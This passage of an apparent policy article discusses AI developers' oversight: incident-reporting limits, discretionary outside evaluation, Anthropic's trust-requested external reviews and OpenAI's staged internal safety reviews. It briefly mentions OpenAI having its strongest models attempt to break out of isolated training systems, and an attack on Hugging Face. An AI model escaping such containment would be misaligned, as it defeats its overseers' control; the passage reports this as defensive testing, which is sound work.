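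Reporting duties are also limited because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's breach in January went unnoticed for about seven months, so a short deadline after discovery would have made little difference to the total delay.

### Outside checks

Outside evaluators are an obvious remedy when the company that profits from a release also writes the tests, sets the threshold and judges the result. But OpenAI and Google each decide when to involve them. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group recommends what to do and the company's leadership decides, with oversight by a board committee. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it considers deeper testing warranted and suitable testers are available. Google involves outsiders where it thinks this appropriate.

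Anthropic gave up some of this discretion in April 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can now request an external review of a risk report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. An outside reviewer could notice that a company had moved a threshold or replaced a hard test with an easier one, but a critical review doesn't by itself stop a training run.

A complementary remedy is to require approval at stages before release. By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. These measures would cover the stage at which the attack on Hugging Face happened. However, the reviews are still internal, and OpenAI's safety group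 and board committee "may" examine the decisions.
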